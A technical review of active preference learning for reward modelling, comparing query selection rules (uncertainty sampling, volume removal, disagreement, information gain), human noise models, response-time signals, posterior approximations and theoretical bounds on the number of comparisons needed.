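The matrix M is the curvature of the information at its peak, with the sign reversed. It reflects how much each direction matters, and a substitute twice as far away in the same direction loses four times as much information. The approximation is accurate only near the peak, so the method uses it to shortlist pairs and then computes the exact information for each one. Computing M takes a lot of computation when there are many dimensions, so the shortlist then uses a simpler score that penalises pairs whose midpoint is far from μ or whose difference is far from 2rv.

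### How well Info-Synth worked

The first experiments used simulated users and randomly scattered items, with five trials of 100 queries each. In four dimensions, Info-Synth located the user more accurately than randomly generated pairs. It also beat an earlier synthesis method, Gauss Search, at a noise level of 0.1, though the two performed very similarly at 0.001. This comparison gives Info-Synth an advantage, because Gauss Search uses a different response model. In ten dimensions with 500 items, a shortlist of the neighbours of each ideal item worked as well as the quadratic formula. With only 100 items, the shortlist eventually stopped improving, whereas the quadratic formula matched an exhaustive search of the pool in less time.

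The second set used real choices between summaries of Reddit posts, from three people with 1,874, 1,010 and 837 comparisons. A language model converted each summary into a vector, which the researchers reduced to 128 dimensions. Shortlisting 60% or 20% of the pairs gave predictions about as accurate as evaluating all of them. The 20% shortlist was much faster but needed slightly more queries. The shortcut therefore works. However, all the active methods shared one response model, so the results aren't evidence that people find very different summaries hard to compare.

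With 128 dimensions, the response model also implies that answers carry little information. If a learner starts out equally uncertain in every direction, almost all of the person's distance from the midpoint of the pair comes from the 127 directions that the question doesn't test. The two items are then nearly the same distance from the person, and the errors in judging those distances are usually larger than the difference between them. At a noise level of 0.3, one of the two levels in the Reddit experiments, an answer about even the best pair would carry only about 0.03 bits.

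In the third set, the learner tuned three settings of a controller that steers a simulated wheeled robot along curved paths. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in every experiment. Choosing from a pool of candidates by information gain came second, sometimes doing about as well, and random pairs came last. A program answered the queries in place of a person, and its answers grew more reliable as the difference in tracking error increased. The response model assumes that very different trajectories are confusing to compare, but they did not confuse the program in this way. The robot results therefore support constructing queries more than they support the new noise model.

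### When the noise model is wrong

Real people can be inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons of chatbot responses, and they favoured the same response only 68% of the time. Answers of "slightly better" were so unreliable that the researchers left them out of their tests. If all the comparisons were equally hard, people who picked their preferred response 80% of the time would be expected to repeat their choice 68% of the time. An answer that reliable carries at most 0.28 bits of information.

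To allow for differences in consistency, researchers often multiply the reward gap by a rationality coefficient β, where 0 means random answers and larger values mean fewer mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) compares a learner that assumes β = 1 with one that first estimates β in a calibration stage. In that stage, the simulated person gave feedback five times according to each of four known reward functions. When feedback was very noisy, the calibrated learner did significantly better than the one that assumed β = 1, and about as well as a learner that knew the true β. The calibration stage matters because a learner cannot determine β from comparisons alone, as Kaufmann and colleagues note in their survey. Doubling β has the same effect on choices as doubling every weight in the reward function.

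Ghosal and colleagues also found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it, so they advise erring on the low side. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function remains among the best explanations of their answers whatever β the learner assumes. But when the person makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises, so a learner that assumes too high a β can nearly rule out that function after a few mistakes.

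This advice comes from experiments with randomly chosen queries, so it concerns how to interpret answers. For choosing pairs, the scaling example suggests that underestimating β is worse than overestimating it. A learner that assumes β = 1 aims for a reward gap of 2.4. If the true β is ¼, the person responds as if the gap were 0.6, and the answer provides about 19% of the information that the best gap would. If the true β is 4, the person responds as if the gap were 9.6, and the answer provides about 1% because the question is far too easy. A learner might therefore do better using a higher β to choose questions than to learn from the answers.

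Larger errors in the model of the person matter more. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases, such as seeing only a few steps ahead. The learner did far worse when it wrongly treated them as noisy but unbiased than when it modeled their biases correctly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) is more reassuring about small errors. It proves that under mild assumptions, the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Both papers mainly concern learning from people's actions, so their results may not hold for comparisons.

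Canal and colleagues tested pairwise comparison queries when the learner's noise model was wrong. They simulated preferences among 10,000 foods, using a map built from 958,479 human similarity judgments. The learner assumed decaying logistic noise, while the simulated people answered with normalised Gaussian noise. Over 80 queries, the mismatch made every method less accurate, but the ranking of methods stayed the same, and selection by information gain still beat random choice.

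A high level of noise can cause problems even when its form matches the model's assumptions. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) tested a rule that picks the pair whose answer is hardest to predict. The rule consistently beat the alternatives, including random choice, until the standard deviation of the noise went above 5. It may have lost this consistent advantage by choosing pairs that were hard to predict only because the answers were so unreliable.

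Biased answers are a different problem, because active selection can make the bias worse. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers a language model that answers in place of people. The model may err in one direction on some pairs and in the opposite direction on the rest, so that the errors cancel over a reference set. An active learner asks about a different mix of pairs, so the errors may no longer cancel, and the learned reward can move away from what people want. Drawing pairs at random from the reference set would preserve the balance, an advantage that none of the noise models above account for.

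### Response time and other signs of certainty

One way to get more information from lopsided comparisons is to record how long people take to answer as well as what they choose. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and timing them requires no extra effort on their part. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a model from psychology in which evidence for A or B builds up at a rate equal to the reward gap, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. The resulting choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the psychological model also predicts how long each decision takes.

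Suppose the threshold is 1 and the person picks the better item 99.8% of the time, as in the scaling example at s = 6. Relative to a tie, this choice gets a weight of 0.01 in estimating the reward. When the learner uses both choices and decision times, the weight is instead the average decision time, which is 0.33. The exact guarantee is more conservative because it uses the shortest average decision time in the dataset for every pair. Even so, decision times recover much of the information that choices alone lose when preferences are strong.

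Some questions also take longer to answer than others. In this model, a tie takes three times as long to decide as a 99.8% preference. If deciding were the only thing that took time, the gap that yields the most information per second would be about 3 instead of 2.4. The shift is smaller because reading or watching the items also takes time.

The paper's simulations, based on three real datasets of choices and response times, measured how often the learner failed to identify a person's favourite option within a time limit. Including response times consistently reduced errors. The worst of the three main methods used choices alone and targeted pairs where the person's preference was weak. It had to guess which pairs those were from its current estimate of the person's preference weights, and people took longer to answer them. In a separate test where the learner knew the true weights and time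 didn't count, targeting weak preferences helped when preferences were moderately strong overall.

Results with language models have been less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to predict larger reward gaps for the faster ones. Ranking within annotators avoids mistaking a worker's general speed for strong preferences. With simulated response times, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. It did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset of text comparisons by 227 crowdworkers. The workers had also rated the strength of each preference and written justifications, which may have obscured the time they spent deciding. Response times are also unreliable when annotators get distracted. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025)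 partly addresses this with a training method that keeps small errors in the timing model from biasing the learned reward.

Other signals in the same dataset worked better. Using the annotators' own ratings of "slight" or "clear" raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Using agreement among annotators raised it by 3.0 points and matched the ordinary model's score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement took four annotations per pair, so matching that score this way would take nearly three times as many annotations as collecting one per pair for the ordinary model.

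## Rules for scoring candidate pairs

A selection rule scores every candidate pair, and the learner asks about the pair with the best score. In all four rules below, the learner first draws M reward functions from its posterior and computes p₁, …, p_M, the probability that the person picks A under each one. The average, p̄, is the learner's predicted probability that the person picks A.

### Four rules

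Uncertainty sampling selects the pair whose answer is hardest to predict, which is the pair with the smallest value of

|p̄ − ½|

*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019) describes two similar rules, maximum entropy and variation ratios. When there are only two possible answers, both select the same pair as uncertainty sampling, because their scores depend only on p̄ and fall as p̄ moves away from ½.

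Ensemble disagreement is the variance of the predictions:

(1/M) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

A disagreement score is high when some sampled reward functions strongly favour A and others strongly favour B. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* used a rule of this kind to choose video clips, using predictions from several neural networks, but called it a crude approximation and said the choice would ideally depend on the expected value of the answer.

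Volume removal builds on the picture of an answer as a cut that eliminates hypotheses. A noisy answer only makes some hypotheses less likely, so *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) measures how much probability the answer takes away. If the person picks A, the Bayesian update multiplies the probability of each reward function by its pᵢ. Before rescaling, the results add up to p̄, so the answer has removed a volume of 1 − p̄. Picking B removes a volume of p̄. The average over the two answers is

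p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) uses a more cautious version that maximises the smaller of the two volumes.

Expected information gain is H(Y) − E[H(Y | θ)], as before. In terms of the sampled predictions, it is

h(p̄) − (1/M) Σ h(pᵢ)

where h(p) is the entropy in bits of a two-way answer with probabilities p and 1 − p.

Both versions of volume removal depend only on p̄ and are highest when p̄ is ½. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, they therefore rank two-way comparisons in the same order as uncertainty sampling, although the reasoning behind them is different. The rankings can differ only if a question has more than two possible answers.

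The table scores six pairs for a learner that has narrowed the reward down to two equally likely functions.

| Pair | Chance of A under each function | p̄ | Volume removed | Disagreement | Information (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identical items | 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly identical | 55% and 45% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.0025 | 0.007 |
| Moderately different | 70% and 30% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.12 |
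| Clearly different | 95% and 5% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Lopsided | 99% and 60% | 79.5% | 0.33 | 0.038 | 0.21 |
| Obvious | 99% and 99% | 99% | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

All four rules reject the obvious pair, and none ranks any pair above the clearly different one. Uncertainty sampling and volume removal give the first four pairs the same score, although the information in them ranges from 0 to 0.71 bits. Disagreement and information gain rank those four in the same order, but disagreement places the lopsided pair just below the moderately different pair, while information gain places it well above.

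The lopsided pair has the higher information gain because one of its possible answers would be very revealing. If the person picks B, the probability of the first reward function falls from 50% to about 2%. With the moderately different pair, either answer moves that probability only to 70% or 30%.

Other papers use "disagreement" differently. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) let each sampled reward function vote for A or B and use the variance of the votes as the score. Because this score ignores how confident the predictions are, the nearly identical pair gets the same top score as the clearly different one. The lopsided pair gets zero because both functions vote for A. In *APReL*, a software library that implements several selection rules, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) use the word for a method that starts from reward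 functions instead of pairs. It looks for two plausible reward functions that disagree, finds the best trajectory for each, and asks the person to compare those trajectories.

### Reducible uncertainty and noise

More answers can reduce the learner's uncertainty about the reward function (epistemic uncertainty) but not the noise in the person's choices (aleatoric uncertainty). Clarke's example of noise is a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7. A program may be very unsure how to label the digit but learn little from being told the label.

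For a two-way answer, the total variance splits exactly into these two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/M) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (1/M) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is half the volume removal score. On the right, the first sum is the noise that would remain if the learner knew the reward function, and the second is ensemble disagreement. For the moderately different pair in the table, 0.25 = 0.21 + 0.04, so most of the uncertainty is noise. Information gain is also the total uncertainty minus the noise, but measured in bits instead of variance.

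Selecting for total uncertainty makes sense when the noise is the same everywhere, because subtracting the noise would lower every score equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Houlsby and colleagues trace the approach to maximum entropy sampling, a method for predicting numerical measurements under that condition. In comparisons, the noise depends on the pair, so leaving it in distorts the ranking. Houlsby and colleagues note that in classification, the same rule can keep selecting noisy examples and examples on the boundary between two classes.

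This problem gets worse as learning goes on. Once the learner has estimated the weights precisely, most of the answers it can't predict are for pairs the person finds almost equally good. Uncertainty sampling and volume removal still give these pairs top scores, even though their disagreement and information gain have fallen almost to zero.

### Why volume removal favours identical items

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues prove that comparing a trajectory with itself achieves the highest possible volume removal score. Suppose a query offers K options and the learner expects the person to pick option q with probability p̄_q. The expected volume removed is

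1 − Σ p̄_q²

The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of their squares is smallest when they all equal 1/K. That smallest sum is K × (1/K)² = 1/K, so no query can score more than 1 − 1/K, which is ½ for a pair. A query whose K options are all the same trajectory reaches this maximum, because the options have equal rewards under every reward function and the person picks each with probability 1/K.

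The published proof averages the squared probabilities over reward functions instead of squaring the averages. A pair of identical items gets the highest score either way. However, the paper also says that an uninformative query scores as high under volume removal as one that carries almost a full bit. This is true only if the averages are squared, as in the formula the researchers use to choose questions. If the squares are averaged, the informative query scores close to zero.

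A query with identical items has an information gain of zero, the lowest possible score. Knowing the reward function wouldn't make the answer easier to predict, so H(Y) and E[H(Y | θ)] are both log₂ K bits and cancel.

Even if a learner bans identical items, volume removal still favours pairs that are nearly identical. In the plate-reaching example, with ideal speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, it rates 4.9 against 5.1 as highly as 1 against 9, because both have p̄ = 50%. Disagreement, measured as the variance of the probabilities, is about 80 times higher for 1 against 9.

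When the questions are slightly off-centre, volume removal breaks the tie in favour of the less informative one. Suppose the learner can ask about 4.0 against 4.2 or about 0 against 8.2. Both pairs have their midpoint at 4.1, so 41% of the possible ideal speeds are closer to the slower option. The learner's forecast that the person will choose the slower option is also 41% for 0 against 8.2, but it is 49% for 4.0 against 4.2, because the person chooses almost at random between such similar speeds. Volume removal therefore selects 4.0 against 4.2, which provides about 0.007 bits, over 0 against 8.2, which provides about 0.74. The more alike two items are, the closer the forecast gets to 50%, wherever the pair's midpoint lies.

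Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier robotics studies, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to imperfect optimisation. A search over continuous trajectories can stop at a local maximum and miss the overall maximum, where the two items are identical. The pair it finds may be more informative than identical items, so a more thorough search could have led to worse questions.

### Tests in simulation and with people

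Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in four simulated environments: an abstract system with a six-dimensional state, a car on a road, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot that reaches for a target with its arm. They drew 100 reward functions at random, simulated a person's answers under each one, and selected every question from a large pool of random pairs. They learned the weights faster with information gain in all four environments, and its score takes about as much computation as the volume removal score.

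Information gain also led to fewer wrong answers, meaning choices of the item with the lower reward. The table gives the average number per simulated person. In the last two columns, the person could also answer "about equal", and the brackets show the average number of those answers.

| Environment | Volume removal | Information gain | Volume removal with "about equal" | Information gain with "about equal" |
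| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract system | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 (11.4) | 1.1 (6.3) |
| Car | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2.2 (11.0) | 1.7 (9.0) |
| Tossing robot | 5.6 | 3.3 | 2.0 (10.7) | 1.3 (8.8) |
| Fetch robot | 5.1 | 3.5 | 2.1 (11.3) | 1.6 (9.1) |

Questions chosen for information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions. So the large difference in the table comes mainly from volume removal selecting unusually hard questions. The simulations favour information gain in one respect, because the simulated people answered according to the same response model that the learner used to calculate it.

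The experiments with real people don't have this advantage. Fifteen participants used the car and tossing simulations, and 12 watched a physical Fetch robot. In each experiment, a participant answered 30 questions in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method had produced each one. After each question, they rated from 1 to 7 how easy it was to choose and said whether they could tell the two options apart.

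Participants rated the information gain questions as easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, and the difference between the methods was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005). At the end of these two simulations, participants compared the best trajectories under the two learned reward functions, again on a seven-point scale. In both simulations, they preferred the trajectory learned from information gain questions (p < 0.05). The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because finding its best trajectory would have taken too much computation.

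These results show that information gain is better than volume removal for real people, but not that it is better than random choice, which the user studies did not include. The participants may also have been more consistent than usual, because they ranked the features by importance before they started.

Volume removal questions may be hard for people to answer. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), 15 people trained a Fetch robot with one demonstration and 15 volume removal questions. One participant found it "tricky" to work out what was being asked and wanted to be told, for example, which trajectory avoided the obstacle better.

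### The "About Equal" option

The simplest way to help someone who can't choose is to let them say so. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" answer to the response model using a parameter δ, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive. If g is the reward gap R(A) − R(B), then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − g))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + g))

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) · P(A) · P(B)

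When δ is zero, the person never answers "about equal", and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With δ = 1, the value used in their simulations, the person gives that answer 46% of the time when the rewards are the same, 22% when they differ by 2, and 4% when they differ by 4.

The option can stop identical items from having the highest volume removal score, depending on the value of δ. With three possible answers, the maximum score is 2/3, reached when all three are equally likely. At δ = 1, identical items produce the answers with probabilities of 27%, 46% and 27%, so they score 0.64. At δ = ln 2, or about 0.69, identical items make all three answers equally likely and score the maximum.

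The "about equal" option also doesn't fix the underlying flaw. Suppose two equally likely reward functions give a pair gaps of +6 and −6. The person's answer would almost settle which function is right, but they would hardly ever say "about equal", so volume removal gives the pair a score of only 0.51. Identical items score higher, even though they still provide no information. This is consistent with the simulations, where the option helped volume removal considerably but learning was still faster with information gain.

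The option also made learning by information gain faster. It reduced the number of wrong answers, and "about equal" also gave the learner information, since it suggests that the reward gap is small. To separate these effects, the researchers ran simulations in which the learner discarded every "about equal" answer. Learning was slower in three of the four environments and hardly changed in the abstract system, so the answers themselves were usually useful. In another test, each simulated person had a different δ between 0 and 2, which the learner had to estimate. The option still helped, but less than when the learner knew δ.

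All of this evidence comes from simulated people, because participants in the user studies had to choose one of the two trajectories. Real contractors had a similar option in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, where they could call two clips equally good or impossible to compare. The learner counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip, which pulls their predicted rewards together, and discarded the pairs that contractors couldn't compare. It has no equivalent of δ, so it can't predict how often people will call a pair equal.

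### Computing the rules for neural networks

All four rules need samples from the posterior. When the reward has only a few weights, the learner can use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a random walk through the possible weights that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 samples. Neural networks have too many weights for this to be practical, so researchers use approximations. Even the small networks in most of Zhou and Biyik's experiments have more than 4,000 weights.

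The most common method is an ensemble, in which each network counts as one sample. The networks start from different random weights and are trained on the answers in different orders. Their predictions tend to agree on pairs similar to those the person has already judged, because they all fit the same answers, but can differ elsewhere. Every extra network has to be trained, so ensembles are usually small. Clarke uses five networks, as do Zhou and Biyik. If five networks each vote for A or B, the variance of the votes can only be 0, 0.16 or 0.24, so it can sort the 150,000 pairs in Zhou and Biyik's pool into only three groups.

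Ensembles take less compute if the networks share most of their parts. Melikidze and colleagues use a frozen language model to turn each prompt and response into a vector, then train several small networks to predict the reward from that vector. The standard deviation of the predictions measures how uncertain the reward of each response is.

Uncertainty about single responses can be misleading for choosing pairs. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward, so one network could score every response 5 points higher than another and still predict the same result for every comparison. The standard deviation of each response's reward across networks would then be large, even though no comparison could reduce it. Computing each network's reward gap between the two responses, then measuring the spread of those gaps, avoids this problem.

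Dropout needs only one network. It switches off a random subset of the weights for each prediction, and each subset counts as a sample. Zhou and Biyik switch off weights with 30% probability and draw 100 samples. This takes much less compute than training 100 networks, but the subsets all come from one trained network, and how much they vary depends partly on the dropout rate the designer picks.

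Other methods approximate the posterior more directly. The Laplace approximation trains one network and fits a Gaussian around its weights, using the curvature of the likelihood to set the width. Last-layer sampling trains the whole network normally, then runs a random walk over only the final layer's weights.

Zhou and Biyik's PreferenceEKF restricts the posterior to a smaller space. It trains the network briefly on eight answers, records how the weights change, and keeps 200 directions that describe those changes. It maintains a Gaussian over these directions and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity from noisy measurements. Each update uses only the newest answer, while the other methods retrain on all of them. A training run took about 12 minutes, compared with almost six hours for the Laplace approximation and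 13 hours for last-layer sampling.

### When the posterior estimate is poor

Uncertainty sampling and volume removal are the least sensitive to errors in the posterior, because they use only the average prediction. If that average is right, it doesn't matter whether the posterior samples are too similar or too varied. A single network can supply the prediction, but the rules still tend to favor noisy pairs.

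Disagreement and information gain depend on the spread of the samples, which is harder to estimate. If all the networks make the same mistake, both scores are close to zero for the pairs whose labels would correct it. If the networks differ only because of their random starting weights, both scores can be high for pairs whose labels would be of little use. Overconfident networks also inflate the scores. Suppose two networks should give A chances of 70% and 30% but instead give 99% and 1%. The estimated information rises from 0.12 to 0.92 bits, close to the maximum of 1 bit.

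The formula for information gain also assumes that the learner updates by Bayes' rule. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that researchers often use the formula with learners that don't, such as those that use dropout. The result still measures disagreement, but it may not be the number of bits the learner will gain.

Treating answers as more reliable than they are can be worse. Some methods eliminate every reward function that conflicts with an answer, and *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) shows that such methods are highly vulnerable to false answers. A single false answer may eliminate the true reward function, in which case every later question compares only wrong hypotheses, whichever rule selects the question.

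In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the benefit of choosing questions by information gain depended on the approximation. They trained reward models on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 questions in each, and measured how well the models predicted other answers from the same simulated person. The score was roughly the average log-likelihood over the run. Compared with random questions, information gain improved the score by 0.12 with an ensemble, 0.04 with the Laplace approximation and 0.03 with last-layer sampling. It improved the score by 0.01 with PreferenceEKF and lowered it by 0.02 with dropout, but neither difference was statistically significant.

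PreferenceEKF with random questions beat the ensemble with information gain by about 0.04, even though information gain gave the ensemble much better results than random choice did. A better posterior therefore helped more than better questions. PreferenceEKF used 100 samples and the ensemble only five, but PreferenceEKF also did better in a separate test where every method used five.

Information gain was the best selection rule overall, followed by disagreement and then uncertainty sampling. It was also the only rule with which no method did significantly worse than random choice. With the other two rules, active selection gave no improvement for PreferenceEKF or last-layer sampling, the two methods that learned best. Disagreement may have been at a disadvantage because it was measured as the variance of votes, which ignore the size of the reward gap.

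Clarke tested the quality of an ensemble's uncertainty estimates more directly, using a task in which a cart has to balance a pole. The learner chose from 50 pairs of clips plus 50 copies of one of those pairs. The simulated person always gave the same answer for the same pair, so repeat questions provided no new information. Random selection would use about half its questions on copies, and it performed much worse with the copies than without them. Selection by information gain was not significantly affected, which suggests that the ensemble's uncertainty was low for pairs it had already learned. Exact copies are the easiest test of this, though, so the result doesn't show that the estimates are accurate for new pairs.

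Uncertainty estimates are likely to be worst at the start, when the networks have seen few answers. Clarke cites an image-recognition experiment in which choosing by information gain did no better than choosing at random for the first 50 labels. The pole-balancing task needed only about 30 comparisons, so the learner may have finished before its estimates were good enough to help.

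## How the value of a pair falls as answers accumulate

Every selection rule scores a pair against the current posterior, so a pair's value depends on earlier answers. Suppose a robot must learn a person's ideal position for one setting, with 1,024 equally likely positions and no noise in the answers. Each question asks on which side of a cut between two neighbouring positions the ideal lies. This is equivalent to asking the person to compare two positions at equal distances from the cut, one on each side. Asking about the middle cut halves the remaining positions, so ten such questions leave only one (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

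If the learner asks about the 1,023 cuts in random order without repeating any, it can't be sure of the position until it has asked about the cuts on both sides of it. On average, the later of those two comes up at question 683, about two-thirds of the way through. The two end positions have only one neighbouring cut, which lowers the overall average to 682.

Almost all of this waste comes from questions whose answers follow from earlier ones. After 100 random cuts, about 20 positions remain, and the next random cut has only a 2% chance of falling among them. If the random learner skips every cut whose answer it can already work out, it needs about 13 questions on average, only three more than if it always cut at the exact middle of the remaining positions.

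The gap between 10 and 682 also depends on requiring the learner to find the exact position. After 100 random cuts, the learner knows the setting to within about 2% of the range, which may be good enough. Halving reaches that precision in six questions.

### Diminishing returns

A cut ten positions above the middle carries almost exactly 1 bit if the learner asks about it first. If the learner has already asked about the middle, the same cut carries 0.07 bits on average, because half the time the first answer implies the second, and otherwise the less likely answer has only a 10 in 512 chance.

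The general property is called submodularity. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, explain it with sensors that each cover part of an area. A new sensor adds less when many others are already in place, because it overlaps with them. Formally, let f(A) be the value of a set of questions A. The function f is submodular if, for every larger set B that contains A and every question e outside B,

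f(A ∪ {e}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {e}) − f(B)

Expected information gain has this property if the answers are independent given the reward function. After the questions in A, a further question e is expected to add

H(Y_e | Y_A) − H(Y_e | θ)

The second term, the noise, does not depend on what the learner has already asked, and more data can only lower the first term on average. This argument fails if the noise in different answers is not independent. For instance, if one distraction corrupts several answers, learning about the distraction can make a later answer more valuable.

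Repeating a question is less informative on average, but a particular answer can make the repeat more informative than the original. The earlier learner gives 90% probability to one of two hypotheses and asks a question the person answers correctly 88% of the time. The question carries 0.19 bits the first time and an average of 0.12 bits the second. The repeat carries only 0.03 bits if the first answer supports the favoured hypothesis, but 0.47 bits if it contradicts it.

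### When to repeat a question

Repeating a question can provide more information only if the answers are noisy. For example, if the two hypotheses start out equally likely and answers are correct 88% of the time, the first answer provides 0.47 bits, the second 0.21 and the third 0.13.

Even so, asking a different question is often better than repeating one. Suppose answers about every cut in the 1,024-position example are correct 88% of the time, and the first answer favours the upper half. Repeating the question would yield 0.21 bits, but asking about the middle of the upper half would yield 0.47. Repeating a question makes sense when surprising answers have moved the centre of the posterior back to an old cut, or when no other question addresses the same uncertainty, for example when only two positions are left.

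All of these figures assume that the person's errors are independent from one answer to the next. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish such random errors from persistent ones, where the person gives the same wrong answer however often the learner asks. A majority vote over repeats reduces random errors but not persistent ones, so for persistent errors they replace the repeats with related questions. To check whether A ranks above B, the learner gathers items that could rank between the two, then asks the person to compare a random selection of them with A and with B. Their guarantee assumes that each of these items has at least a one-in-three chance of ranking between A and B. Real people's errors fall between these two types. The participants who repeated chatbot comparisons after three days often changed their answers, but someone asked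 twice in a minute may remember the first answer and repeat it.

### How many questions any method needs

Because each two-way answer carries at most one bit, there is a minimum number of questions that no selection rule can beat. Canal and colleagues derive it for a person whose ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. They measure the remaining uncertainty by the determinant of the posterior covariance raised to the power 1/d, which is a kind of average variance per dimension. To bring this below ε, any method needs on average at least

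(d/2) log₂(1 / (2πeε))

questions. The count therefore grows in proportion to d·log(1/ε). For ε = 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.01 in each direction, the minimum is about 18 questions in four dimensions and 46 in ten. A companion result puts a floor under the typical error of the estimate, and that floor takes d further answers to halve.

They also prove an upper bound for one particular method, which splits the posterior into two equally probable halves along the direction where it is widest. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of questions is at most

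d log(1/ε) + d² log(1/ε) / (εk²)

where k is the smallest sharpness of any cut the method uses. The first term matches the minimum, and it is all that remains if the person never makes mistakes. The second is the price of noise. Once the posterior is narrow compared with the noise, the information in an answer shrinks with the square of the posterior's width, so the number of questions grows with 1/ε. Halving the width from there makes the second term more than four times as large. Canal and colleagues suspect that the true minimum also rises with noise, and that its absence from their lower bound is an artefact of the proof.

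The upper bound assumes logistic noise, answers that are independent given the ideal point, and a learner that can construct any pair. It also applies to the volume of the posterior, not the error. A long, thin posterior can have a small volume and still leave the ideal point very uncertain in one direction.

### Active and random ranking

Jamieson and Nowak prove a strong result in favour of active questions. They consider n items at known positions in d dimensions and a person who ranks them by distance from an ideal point. The number of possible rankings then grows only like n²ᵈ, rather than n!, so a ranking contains about 2d·log₂ n bits.

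Their algorithm takes the items in random order and compares each new item with the earlier ones, skipping any comparison whose answer already follows from the geometry. It does not search for the best question. On average, it needs at most a constant times d·log₂ n comparisons. Once the learner has ranked k items, the chance that a comparison with a new item is not already settled falls roughly as 1/k². The saving is the same as in the 1,024-position example, where most of it came from skipping implied answers.

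A learner that draws pairs at random, by contrast, has to ask about almost all of them. In d dimensions, at least d dividing planes border the region that contains the person's ideal point, and the learner needs the answer for every one. With 100 items in ten dimensions, a random sample must include about 4,600 of the 4,950 pairs to have a 50% chance of fixing the ranking. Such a ranking contains about 100 bits, so finding it takes at least about 100 comparisons. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum, which would be about 200 comparisons here.

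This result assumes that the positions are known, every answer is correct, and every possible ranking is equally likely. The advantage also holds only on average, because in two or more dimensions some arrangements require at least n − 1 questions. The random learner fails to recover the whole ranking exactly, but we can infer little from that about how soon it would get the ranking nearly right.

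The result holds in a weaker form when some answers are wrong. If each answer is wrong with probability p, and errors are independent even when a question is repeated, then repeating questions and taking the majority answer multiplies the number of questions by about 1/(1 − 2p)² and a logarithmic factor. The first multiplier is 1.7 for an error rate of 12% and 100 for 45%. Jamieson and Nowak also have a version for persistent errors, which repeating a question doesn't correct. They tested it on human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were, using a two-dimensional map of the sounds. It requested 14.5% of the comparisons, and its results differed from 31% of the human judgments, compared with 23% for a map fitted to all the judgments.

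Handling noise well can matter more than choosing pairs actively. In their food simulations, Canal and colleagues adapted this ranking method to estimate a person's ideal point, using majority votes to filter out errors. It did worse than choosing pairs at random and using a Bayesian estimate.

The advantage also shrinks when the learner has no model of how the items relate to one another. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (2016) scores each item by its chance of beating a randomly chosen rival. Finding the top k of n items with random comparisons takes on the order of n log n / Δ² comparisons, where Δ is the difference in score between the items ranked k and k + 1. An active learner can concentrate on the items near that boundary, which helps a great deal in some cases and little in others. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) reports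 that, with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons on two datasets, active ranking estimated the scores almost exactly as accurately as counting wins and was harder to run in parallel.

### What greedy selection guarantees

A learner that always asks the currently best question is greedy, since it ignores how questions might work together later. Submodularity limits how much information it loses this way. Because of diminishing returns, at least one question in the best possible list of k questions must close 1/k or more of the gap between the information gathered so far and that list's total. The greedy choice does at least as well, so after k questions the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%.

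Greedy selection therefore obtains at least 63% of the information that the best list of the same length would give. Bıyık and colleagues state the result for comparison queries as a limit on the number of questions: greedy selection needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best list to obtain a fraction 1 − ε of its information, or about three times as many for 95%. They assume a finite set of candidate queries and ignore errors from sampling the posterior.

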